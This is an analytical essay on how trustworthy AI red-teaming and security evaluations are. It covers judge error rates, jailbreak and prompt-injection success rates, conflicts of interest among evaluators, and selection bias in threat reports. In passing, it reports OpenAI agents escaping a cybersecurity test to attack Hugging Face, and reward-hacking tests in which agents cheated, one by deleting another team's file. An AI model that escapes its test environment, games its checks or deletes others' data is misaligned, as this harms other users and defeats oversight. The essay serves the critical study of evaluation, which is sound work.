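The problem affects tools that companies use. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, the NVIDIA tool described earlier. Most of Garak's judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers, who work for Fujitsu, compared its default judges with an AI judge on 25 categories of attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. The researchers estimated that a reported score could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction.

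Erez and colleagues used another AI model as a referee between the default judges and the AI judge. In the 22 disputed categories, the referee agreed with the default judges 72% of the time and with the AI judge 89% of the time. It agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. The default judges did better in four categories, so replacing all of them is not the best policy. Using the AI judge throughout added only about $5 to the cost of a scan, so cost is a poor reason to leave a judge unchecked.

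Testers can correct a score if they know the judge's error rates. Rearranging the formula gives a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). In the example, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for one system and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the other. The correction requires the judge's TPR and FPR for each system. A single accuracy figure is not enough, since it was 80% for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the error rates for each system, but few do.

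### The choice of goals and attacks

A high success rate can also mean that the requests were harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models in the political activities category, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so.

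The same problem makes it risky to compare categories. If a model scores worse on adult content than on hate speech, it may be weaker there, or the testers may have written adult content requests that were more likely to succeed. A comparison would make more sense if the requests in both categories were a sample of what the product's users send.

An attack success rate depends on the choice of attacks as much as on the choice of goals. Gray Swan built the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures from a public competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, and reports the share of behaviours for which an attack works. For the Opus 4.5 test, Gray Swan used attacks that had proved effective against several models. The 4.7% therefore measures the success of an attacker who starts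 with some of the most effective known attacks. An ordinary attacker would probably do worse, though Anthropic acknowledges that a skilled one who could study the model's particular weaknesses might do better.

An automated attacker may also be more effective against some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by Beam's developer, includes results from Shade but warns that the attacker had trained against Claude models. This may have made it better at attacking Claude than Beam, in which case Beam would look safer by comparison than it is.

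Comparing successive versions of one company's model raises the same difficulty. In Anthropic's test of computer use, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts. In a similar test in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a rate of 78.6%, also with extended thinking and without additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Readers can't tell from the two percentages whether the newer model was much easier to attack or the test had become harder, since Anthropic had responded to the earlier 0% by promising to develop stronger attacks.

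### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested R1's security. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated attack on R1 and several other models. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the attack found a jailbreak.

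R1 failed on all 50 requests. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, o1 failed on 26% of them, or 13, and the other four models failed on 36% to 96%.

With only 50 requests, some of the difference could be luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. The simplest method breaks down at 100%, where it gives a range of zero width, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. For x successes in n trials, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

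[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For R1, with x = 50 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 93% to 100%. For o1, with x = 13, it runs from about 16% to 40%. Luck in drawing the requests cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Cisco had much less reason to single R1 out as the only model that failed completely. The model that scored 96% failed on 48 requests, two fewer than R1, and its interval of 87% to 99% overlaps R1's.

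The intervals cover only the luck of the draw from HarmBench. They leave out several other sources of doubt:

- **Requests.** HarmBench is not a sample of what people ask R1 in practice, so the result cannot show how often R1 gives harmful answers to its users.
- **Attempts.** Cisco does not report how many times the attack tried each request, or whether every model faced the same number of attempts.
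- **Judging.** Cisco combined automatic detection of refusals with human checks, but it gives no error rates.
- **Version and settings.** Cisco's description of its method names o1-preview, an early version of o1, while its results refer to o1. It ran the models at the setting that makes responses least random, which makes the test easier to repeat but may not match ordinary use.

Even so, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole 74-point gap. The test is good evidence that R1 resisted this attack far less well than OpenAI's model did, but poor evidence for Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged R1's safety. Showing that would require comparing R1 with a similar model trained differently.

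An attack success rate of zero needs the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The Wilson interval for that result runs from zero to about 3%.

The 0% for Opus 4.5 in computer use is probably much less certain. All the other rates Anthropic gives for 200 attempts in that test (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 goals. No successes in 14 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. So few goals would also explain why, in the same table, attacks on an older model, Sonnet 4.5, succeeded more often with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), since the difference would be only one goal.

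### Cisco's test of 15 models

In May 2026, Cisco published a much larger study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models from five companies. In the single-turn test, the attacker sent one message and the model replied once. Each model received the same 2,006 messages. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies. The multi-turn test included 6,986 attacks across the 15 models.

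| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

The two tests ranked the models differently. In the single-turn test, Nova 2 Lite failed almost twice as often as Gemini 3 Pro, so a buyer who saw only those results would prefer Gemini 3 Pro. In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models, and Gemini 3 Pro had the second highest. Eight models had rates that differed by more than 15 percentage points between the tests, and Conley and Chang recommend that companies review any model with such a gap before using it.

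Comparing the single-turn and multi-turn rates cannot establish that longer conversations weaken Gemini's defences. An attacker who can send several messages can also stop after one, so with the same goals and equally good attacks, the multi-turn rate should be at least as high as the single-turn rate. For all three of Amazon's Nova models, it was much lower. The two tests must therefore have differed in something besides the length of the conversation, such as the goals, the attacks or the way of counting successes. That difference could also account for part of the rise in Gemini's rate from 18.10% in the single-turn test to 73.35% in the multi-turn test.

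The two versions of Grok provide a cleaner comparison, because Conley and Chang ran the same tests on the model with its reasoning mode on and off. The multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on. A published score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would be little use to a buyer who did not know which setting the testers used. It could also mislead a company that uses a product built on the model, since the product's maker chooses the setting and may not disclose it.

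Conley and Chang acknowledge several limits. Cisco's team chose the test material partly because it included attacks with high success rates, so the percentages describe performance against a deliberately difficult collection. The team also relied on existing records of which attacks had succeeded instead of judging the responses again, and it gives no figures for the accuracy of the original judging.

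The margins of error for the multi-turn test are probably too small because they are calculated as if each attack were a separate trial. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, nearly five per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. On average, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, 466 independent trials would give a margin of about four percentage points either way. If all the attacks in each conversation had the same result, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the margin would be about nine points.

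A nine-point margin doesn't change the contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite, which are 65 points apart, but it matters a great deal among the models with low multi-turn rates. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI rank just behind Nova 2 Lite, with rates between 11.16% and 13.53%. Even if every attack were independent, each of those rates would have a margin of about three points, so the study gives no good reason to prefer one of the six to another.

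## Who pays, and how payment can bend findings

Payment can influence findings even when the tester invents nothing, because the tester has to decide when to stop attacking, how severe a borderline result is and which percentage goes in the headline. A firm that works for a developer benefits from pleasing it, while a firm that publishes results to attract buyers does better if those results worry them. Many vendors earn money both ways.

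### Depending on the developer

The bank's vendor hopes for more work, so it may soften its findings even without being asked. This incentive matters most in close calls, such as whether to rate a partial leak "high" or "medium".

For tests of leading models, access can matter more than fees, because only the lab can let outsiders test an unreleased model or read its internal logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an investigator can depend on a lab without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, charged OpenAI nothing but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. METR's team planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, after OpenAI invited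 it back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps. METR thought the wider access greatly strengthened its report. But OpenAI could have refused that access, and an investigator who wants access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

Labs can also restrict what testers publish. One developer wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that outsiders can freely publish tests of the released model, but that results from the red teaming period are confidential or need the developer's approval.

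Individual testers also have careers to consider. METR disclosed that one person who worked on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case to criticise proposed independence rules that cover only current employment. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past ties too, and PNAS asks about the previous four years.

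An evaluator that refuses fees can still have financial ties to the companies it evaluates. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Such donors have much less control than a client does, but their wealth presumably rises and falls with the value of the companies Transluce evaluates. Few commercial vendors publish comparable figures.

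### Depending on worried buyers

A vendor's public research is also advertising. A security chief who reads that most models fail under attack may order a test, and a vendor that also develops protective software, as HiddenLayer does, can promote that software in the same article.

An assessor's investor can benefit from bad findings about a competitor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an outside assessor of OpenAI's work. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire is partly owned by a company that could benefit from damaging findings about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

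Gray Swan, which ran the prompt injection tests on Claude Opus 4.5, has a financial reason to please AI labs and another to alarm the businesses that use their models. Its sales page for labs, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and advertises that labs cite Gray Swan more than any other AI red teaming partner. A lab is more likely to cite a flattering result than an embarrassing one. But Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, which monitors and protects AI systems while they run, according to the company's *Latest News*. Businesses have more reason to buy Cygnal if the models they use are easy to attack.

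These two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different documents. One would expect reassurance in a lab's system card and alarm in a vendor's blog post about the dangers of AI. A result that goes against these expectations deserves more weight, such as a serious flaw that a lab reports in its own new model.

### What restrains vendors

Many clients want an assessment to find flaws. If a bank's chatbot leaks account details after launch, the bank will bear most of the cost, so its engineers would rather have a vendor find the flaw before an attacker does. But a client that needs a certificate for a regulator or a customer may prefer the vendor that finds the fewest flaws.

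Prizes reward the discovery of flaws more directly. Gray Swan runs public contests, called the Arena, in which outsiders try to break anonymised models. By its count, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Contestants gain nothing by going easy on a model, but the organiser decides what counts as a success and may share the cost with the companies whose models are being tested. Gray Swan said that it "and leading AI labs" were offering the $300,000 prize pool for its October relaunch, which Kahn (2026) also reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

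Competitors can expose bad work if they can see it. The Fujitsu researchers could measure the errors of Garak's judges because NVIDIA publishes the tool. Nobody outside the contract can do the same for a confidential report, so reputation is a weaker restraint on private assessments than on public ones. Firms also benefit from a reputation for whatever buyers want. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors could win business with a reputation for leniency.

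### An experiment with paid auditors

The best causal evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and kept it for the rest.

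| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college returned to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers set auditors' fees according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

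The researchers also back-checked some plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors, to find out how truthful that system was. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which probably attracted less attention than reporting an exceptionally clean plant would have.

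The experimental system cut this kind of false report by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more truthfully under the new one.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

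Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They explain why one change might have failed without the others. An auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do little if a plant could keep rehiring a lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements, as it usually seems to have been. Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000.

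### What carries over to AI testing

The usual arrangement in Gujarat closely resembles a private AI assessment, in which the client picks the tester, pays and receives the report. The experiment gives good reason to think that this arrangement can corrupt reports even under strict formal rules. Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing one plant for more than three years in a row, and threatened to strike them off for false reports. Disclosure would not have helped much either, because everyone already knew who paid the auditors, and the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

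The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to AI testing. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI testing differs in at least one way that probably makes its reports more honest: the plants had to buy audits that could only get them into trouble, whereas the bank in the earlier example wants to know whether its chatbot leaks information. The Gujarat result is a better guide to tests that a company commissions to satisfy a regulator, reassure investors or fill a section of a system card.

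Back-checks would also need adapting. A pollution level has a true value that a second team can measure with the same equipment. A vendor's score on a fixed set of prompts is fairly similar, since a second team could rerun the prompts on the same version. An open-ended search for new flaws is harder to check, because if a second team finds something the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, less skilled or just unlucky. One way around this, from an economic theory the researchers mention, is for whoever commissions the inspection to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. For an AI system, that would mean planting a known flaw before the testers start.

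Repeating a test can also be expensive. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as harmful as it could make them, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Because this took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results "rather than repeat similar work". Their review could catch a flawed method, but it did not measure the models' harmfulness a second time.

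Random assignment might be the hardest part to copy. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and any certified firm could measure smoke and waste water. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Random assignment would also require a lab to open an unreleased model to testers it had not chosen.

### Gray Swan's ranking of AI models

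On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of models on safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The benchmark that received the most attention measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task by passing its checks without doing the work properly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

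Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table lists the results alongside the commercial ties named in Gray Swan's own material and in press reports.

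| Developer | Named tie to Gray Swan | Reward hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses its platform | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | Uses its platform | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| Google | None | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | None | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Four open-weight models, including Nvidia's | Nvidia is a partner on 12 new benchmarks | 16.6% to 44.1% |

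Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The exact number of runs per model is unclear. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Scores such as 4.1% and 62.8% are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several variants.

The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs when comparing models. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%, and a model that always cheated in two would score 8%. The gap between Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% could therefore come from a single scenario. Gray Swan's own margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash either always or never cheated in each scenario, the margin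 around its 62.8% score would be about 19 points either way, which leaves it far above OpenAI's models.

The commercial ties are easy to find, but they aren't listed beside the scores. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), Gray Swan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. The title implies that other labs are customers too, so "none" in the table means only that no tie is named. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, by Madrona, a Gray Swan investor, counts eleven system cards from the same three labs that cite Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists Zico Kolter as a co-founder and the chief scientist. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, which is a closer tie than a testing contract.

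Gray Swan does disclose the general conflict. Faisal reports that the company says it pays for the public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article, reports that it also says it keeps editorial control. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but does not mark which of the ranked developers are customers. The page's change log shows that Gray Swan added a credit to Meta on the reward hacking benchmark on 2 December, but the entry does not specify what Meta contributed.

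Two named customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, took the seven best places for reward hacking. Favouritism would produce that pattern, but there are at least two innocent explanations. Labs that spend more on safety may both buy more tests and build models that cheat less. Customers may also learn from what they buy. For example, Gray Swan sells labs a stream of successful attacks to train on, which could improve their scores on its other tests of resistance to attack without any favouritism.

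The prompt injection results are hard to explain as favouritism. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with chances of 2.3% and 2.5% that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, although Nvidia is Gray Swan's partner on the new benchmarks.

A customer can also influence findings less visibly, by helping to correct a test. According to *Gray Swan*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and corrected grading errors in one of Gray Swan's older benchmarks, and Anthropic published the corrected scores. A lab has more reason to look for attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successful than for successful attacks that the judge missed. If the lab reports only the first kind of error, the final score can be too favourable even if every correction is valid.

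Gray Swan can also use the tracker to promote its own product. The same change log records new prompt injection results for the Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is a Gray Swan product, so the company appears to be ranking a version of the model that it protected itself. The label makes this visible, and the protection may well work. But Gray Swan writes and runs the test, and a large difference between the protected and unprotected versions would help it sell Cygnet. This result therefore needs an outside check more than any other in the tracker.

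Outsiders cannot easily check Gray Swan's results, because it keeps the test items private. It has a good reason to, since public items could end up in the data that developers use to train new models, and a high score might then reflect memory more than good behaviour. Gray Swan publishes its charts and their data for anyone to reuse, so a critic can recalculate an average or look for a scenario that distorts it. But the critic cannot rerun the scenarios, or check whether the agent in the storage example could have known that the file was in use. Gray Swan could make checking easier by publishing items once it retires them, or by letting an independent group rerun a random sample in confidence, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

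### Scale AI's comparison on cyber misuse

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, published a smaller comparison on 24 November 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale gave six models 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyberattacks. A language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model (one its developer does not release for download) stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

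Chance cannot explain differences of that size, since 1,849 prompts give a margin of error of only about two points around the 44%. But the test is narrower than its headline, because each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

Scale openly does this work for "frontier labs, enterprises, and public sector clients". Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. The headline figures identify the models only by type, so a reader cannot match them to Scale's customers. Leaving out the names is weak evidence of favouritism, because it spares customers and their competitors alike from embarrassment. The bigger problem is that nobody can try to reproduce the 44% figure without knowing which model to download.

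The pull towards alarm is easier to see in the article than in the numbers. Oathout and colleagues open with a week of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator. They acknowledge that, as far as anyone knew, neither AI nor an attack had caused the failures, then ask the reader to imagine the same week "caused on purpose". Other parts of the article go against Scale's interest in frightening buyers. They write that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

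## Which findings are published: threat reports and case studies

Most paid assessments stay confidential, so the public reads only the findings that someone decided to release. This selection can mislead readers even when every published finding is true.

### How selection misleads

In an invented example, a vendor carries out 200 engagements in a year and finds a severe flaw in 20 of them, or 10%. It publishes 30% of the severe cases, because they make good stories, and 2% of the others.

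| Result | Engagements | Share published | Expected number published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| No severe flaw | 180 | 2% | 3.6 |
| Total | 200 | | 9.6 |

Severe cases make up 62.5% of what the public reads (6 out of 9.6) and 10% of what the vendor found.

More generally, let p be the true share of severe cases, s the share of severe cases that the vendor publishes, and r the share of other cases that it publishes. The severe share among published cases is then:

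ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

Only the ratio of s to r matters, and here it is 15. The true odds of a severe case are 1 to 9, and selection multiplies them by 15 to give 15 to 9, so 62.5% of published cases are severe. Reading more cases would make readers more confident in this figure without correcting it. Ten vendors with the same habits would publish about 96 cases, and 62.5% of those would still be severe.

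Selection can also make systems look safer than they are. A vendor usually needs the client's permission to publish a case study, and a bank has little reason to let anyone publicize that its chatbot leaked account balances. If the vendor in the example could publish only 1% of the severe cases and 5% of the others, severe cases would make up about 2% of the published ones. So a reader who knows only that case studies are selective can't tell whether the danger is higher or lower than it appears.

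The vendor could remove most of this problem without naming a client by adding one sentence, such as "we tested 200 systems last year and found a severe flaw in 20". Few case studies include such a sentence, and the five from Microsoft's red team do not.

### Whom commercial threat reports leave out

Older research on hacking shows this kind of selection. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared how often public threat reports by security companies and by independent research centres covered attacks on civil society, meaning groups such as activists, journalists and charities. According to iGuRu (2020), a Greek technology site, 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) mentioned such targets, and only 22 (3.5%) were mainly about them. Most of the independent centres' reports were mainly about them.

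Maschmeyer and his colleagues describe two stages of selection. Companies look at only some threats, and they publish "a subset of the subset". Both stages favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims, since civil society groups can't afford expensive defences and so are unattractive customers. Deibert's *A Tale of Two Cyber Conflicts* describes threat reporting as a public good that private firms mostly supply. Anyone can use a published report without paying, so a firm has little commercial reason to publish one that won't attract customers.

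The counts alone do not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The independent centres also select what they report. Deibert works at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which specialises in attacks on civil society, so its reports presumably focus on them. Still, the comparison shows that a reader's picture of who gets hacked depends heavily on who publishes the reports. The three researchers also traced how reporting on attacks against civil society unfolded in three cases, which is more direct evidence of neglect than the counts.

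Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' public reporting is a "great and rich source" on threats but leaves out a significant part of the activity. AI testing probably has a similar gap. Banks and labs pay for the tests, so vendors learn more about the failures that worry these clients than about failures that mainly hurt people who will never commission a test.

### Why surveys do not solve the problem

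A company could try to avoid selection by surveying a random sample of people or firms, but this may work badly for estimating financial losses. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) found that most surveys of cybercrime losses depended on a small minority of very large answers. Sometimes just one or two people supplied most of the estimate. The researchers also pointed out that nobody verifies the answers.

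Suppose a survey asks 2,000 people in a country of 50 million adults how much they lost to cybercrime. Each answer stands for 25,000 people. One respondent who wrongly reports a loss of $40,000 adds $1 billion to the national estimate, and no one can cancel the mistake by reporting a negative loss.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that readers could place "no faith whatever" in such findings. *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), published on the Shostack + Friends Blog by one of their colleagues, quotes that verdict but argues for a small exception. Yes-or-no questions are a reasonable candidate for that exception, because a single respondent cannot distort the result much. In Cobalt's survey of 455 security professionals, one wrong answer would move a percentage by about 0.2 points. The answers would still be unverified, and the people who chose to respond might differ from those who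 did not.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. In the April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of them were researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two were employees of the company Safe Security.

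The paper reached its total of 2,811 by labelling eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and adding up all of their attacks, as its tables show.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Labelled AI-enabled in the calculation | Source cited beside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Website predicting AI attacks in 2025 |
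| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security vendor |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security vendor |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security vendor |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272 attacks** | |

These ten groups come from a table headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors". Their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811, so the denominator leaves out every other ransomware group. The 80.83% is eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten, and Siegel and colleagues had picked all ten for their association with AI, so it does not measure AI's share of ransomware in general. Elsewhere they write that the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight groups' share of all attacks would be about 65%.

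The numerator has a worse problem because it includes every attack by a labelled group. If a gang used a chatbot once to polish an email, all its attacks that year would count. Siegel and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a group used AI. Of the eight sources cited beside the labels, only two mention AI in their titles. The title of one, about Akira, describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is no evidence about the 314 attacks in 2024.

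The other concerns FunkSec, for which the evidence is better. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) that several researchers have judged that a language model helped write FunkSec's software. FunkSec accounts for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%.

The claim is also stronger in some parts of the paper than in others. The main text attributes the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", which could be true even if AI played no part in most of the attacks. The summary says that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle calls the attacks "AI-Driven".

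Safe Security had a commercial interest in the subject. Its *What Is Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* promotes AI agents for managing cyber risk, and the working paper recommends AI-driven risk assessment with a footnote to the company's website. One of the two Safe Security authors was a co-founder. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. None of this shows that anyone meant to exaggerate, and a reader can find the paper's errors without knowing about the funding.

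### How the figure spread and came down

MIT Sloan publicised the paper in a post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a digest of reporting by The Register. Trade and investment sites then repeated the number. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and called the statistic "comprehensive, real-world data". Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* applied the figure to all recent attacks worldwide. It credited only MIT and did not mention that a security company had co-written the paper.

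Two well-known security researchers objected. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont wrote that the paper said "without any evidence" that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitored. Marcus Hutchins complained that the paper seemed to count any group that had used AI for anything, and never explained how anyone knew it had. He added that several of the groups the paper named had died out before 2023.

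These criticisms differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Any reader can confirm that the paper does not explain how its authors identified AI use. Beaumont's and Hutchins's claims about particular gangs are expert testimony, and they did not publish the records behind them. The point about defunct groups is correct for examples elsewhere in the paper, such as Emotet. It does not affect the 80.83%, because all eight groups in that calculation have recorded attacks in both 2023 and 2024.

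MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. His call for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure, which was given to two decimal places.

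The school also rewrote its post. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about removing references to the paper. It still warns that criminals regularly use AI, but gives no percentage.

Corrections elsewhere were less consistent. TechRadar covered the withdrawal and noted that "several outlets" had cited the figure. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, TechRadar was one of them and had published an article claiming that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. Its new article did not mention the earlier one, which had no link to the correction.

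### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Its researchers came across the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether security products recognise them. PromptLock used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code as it ran.

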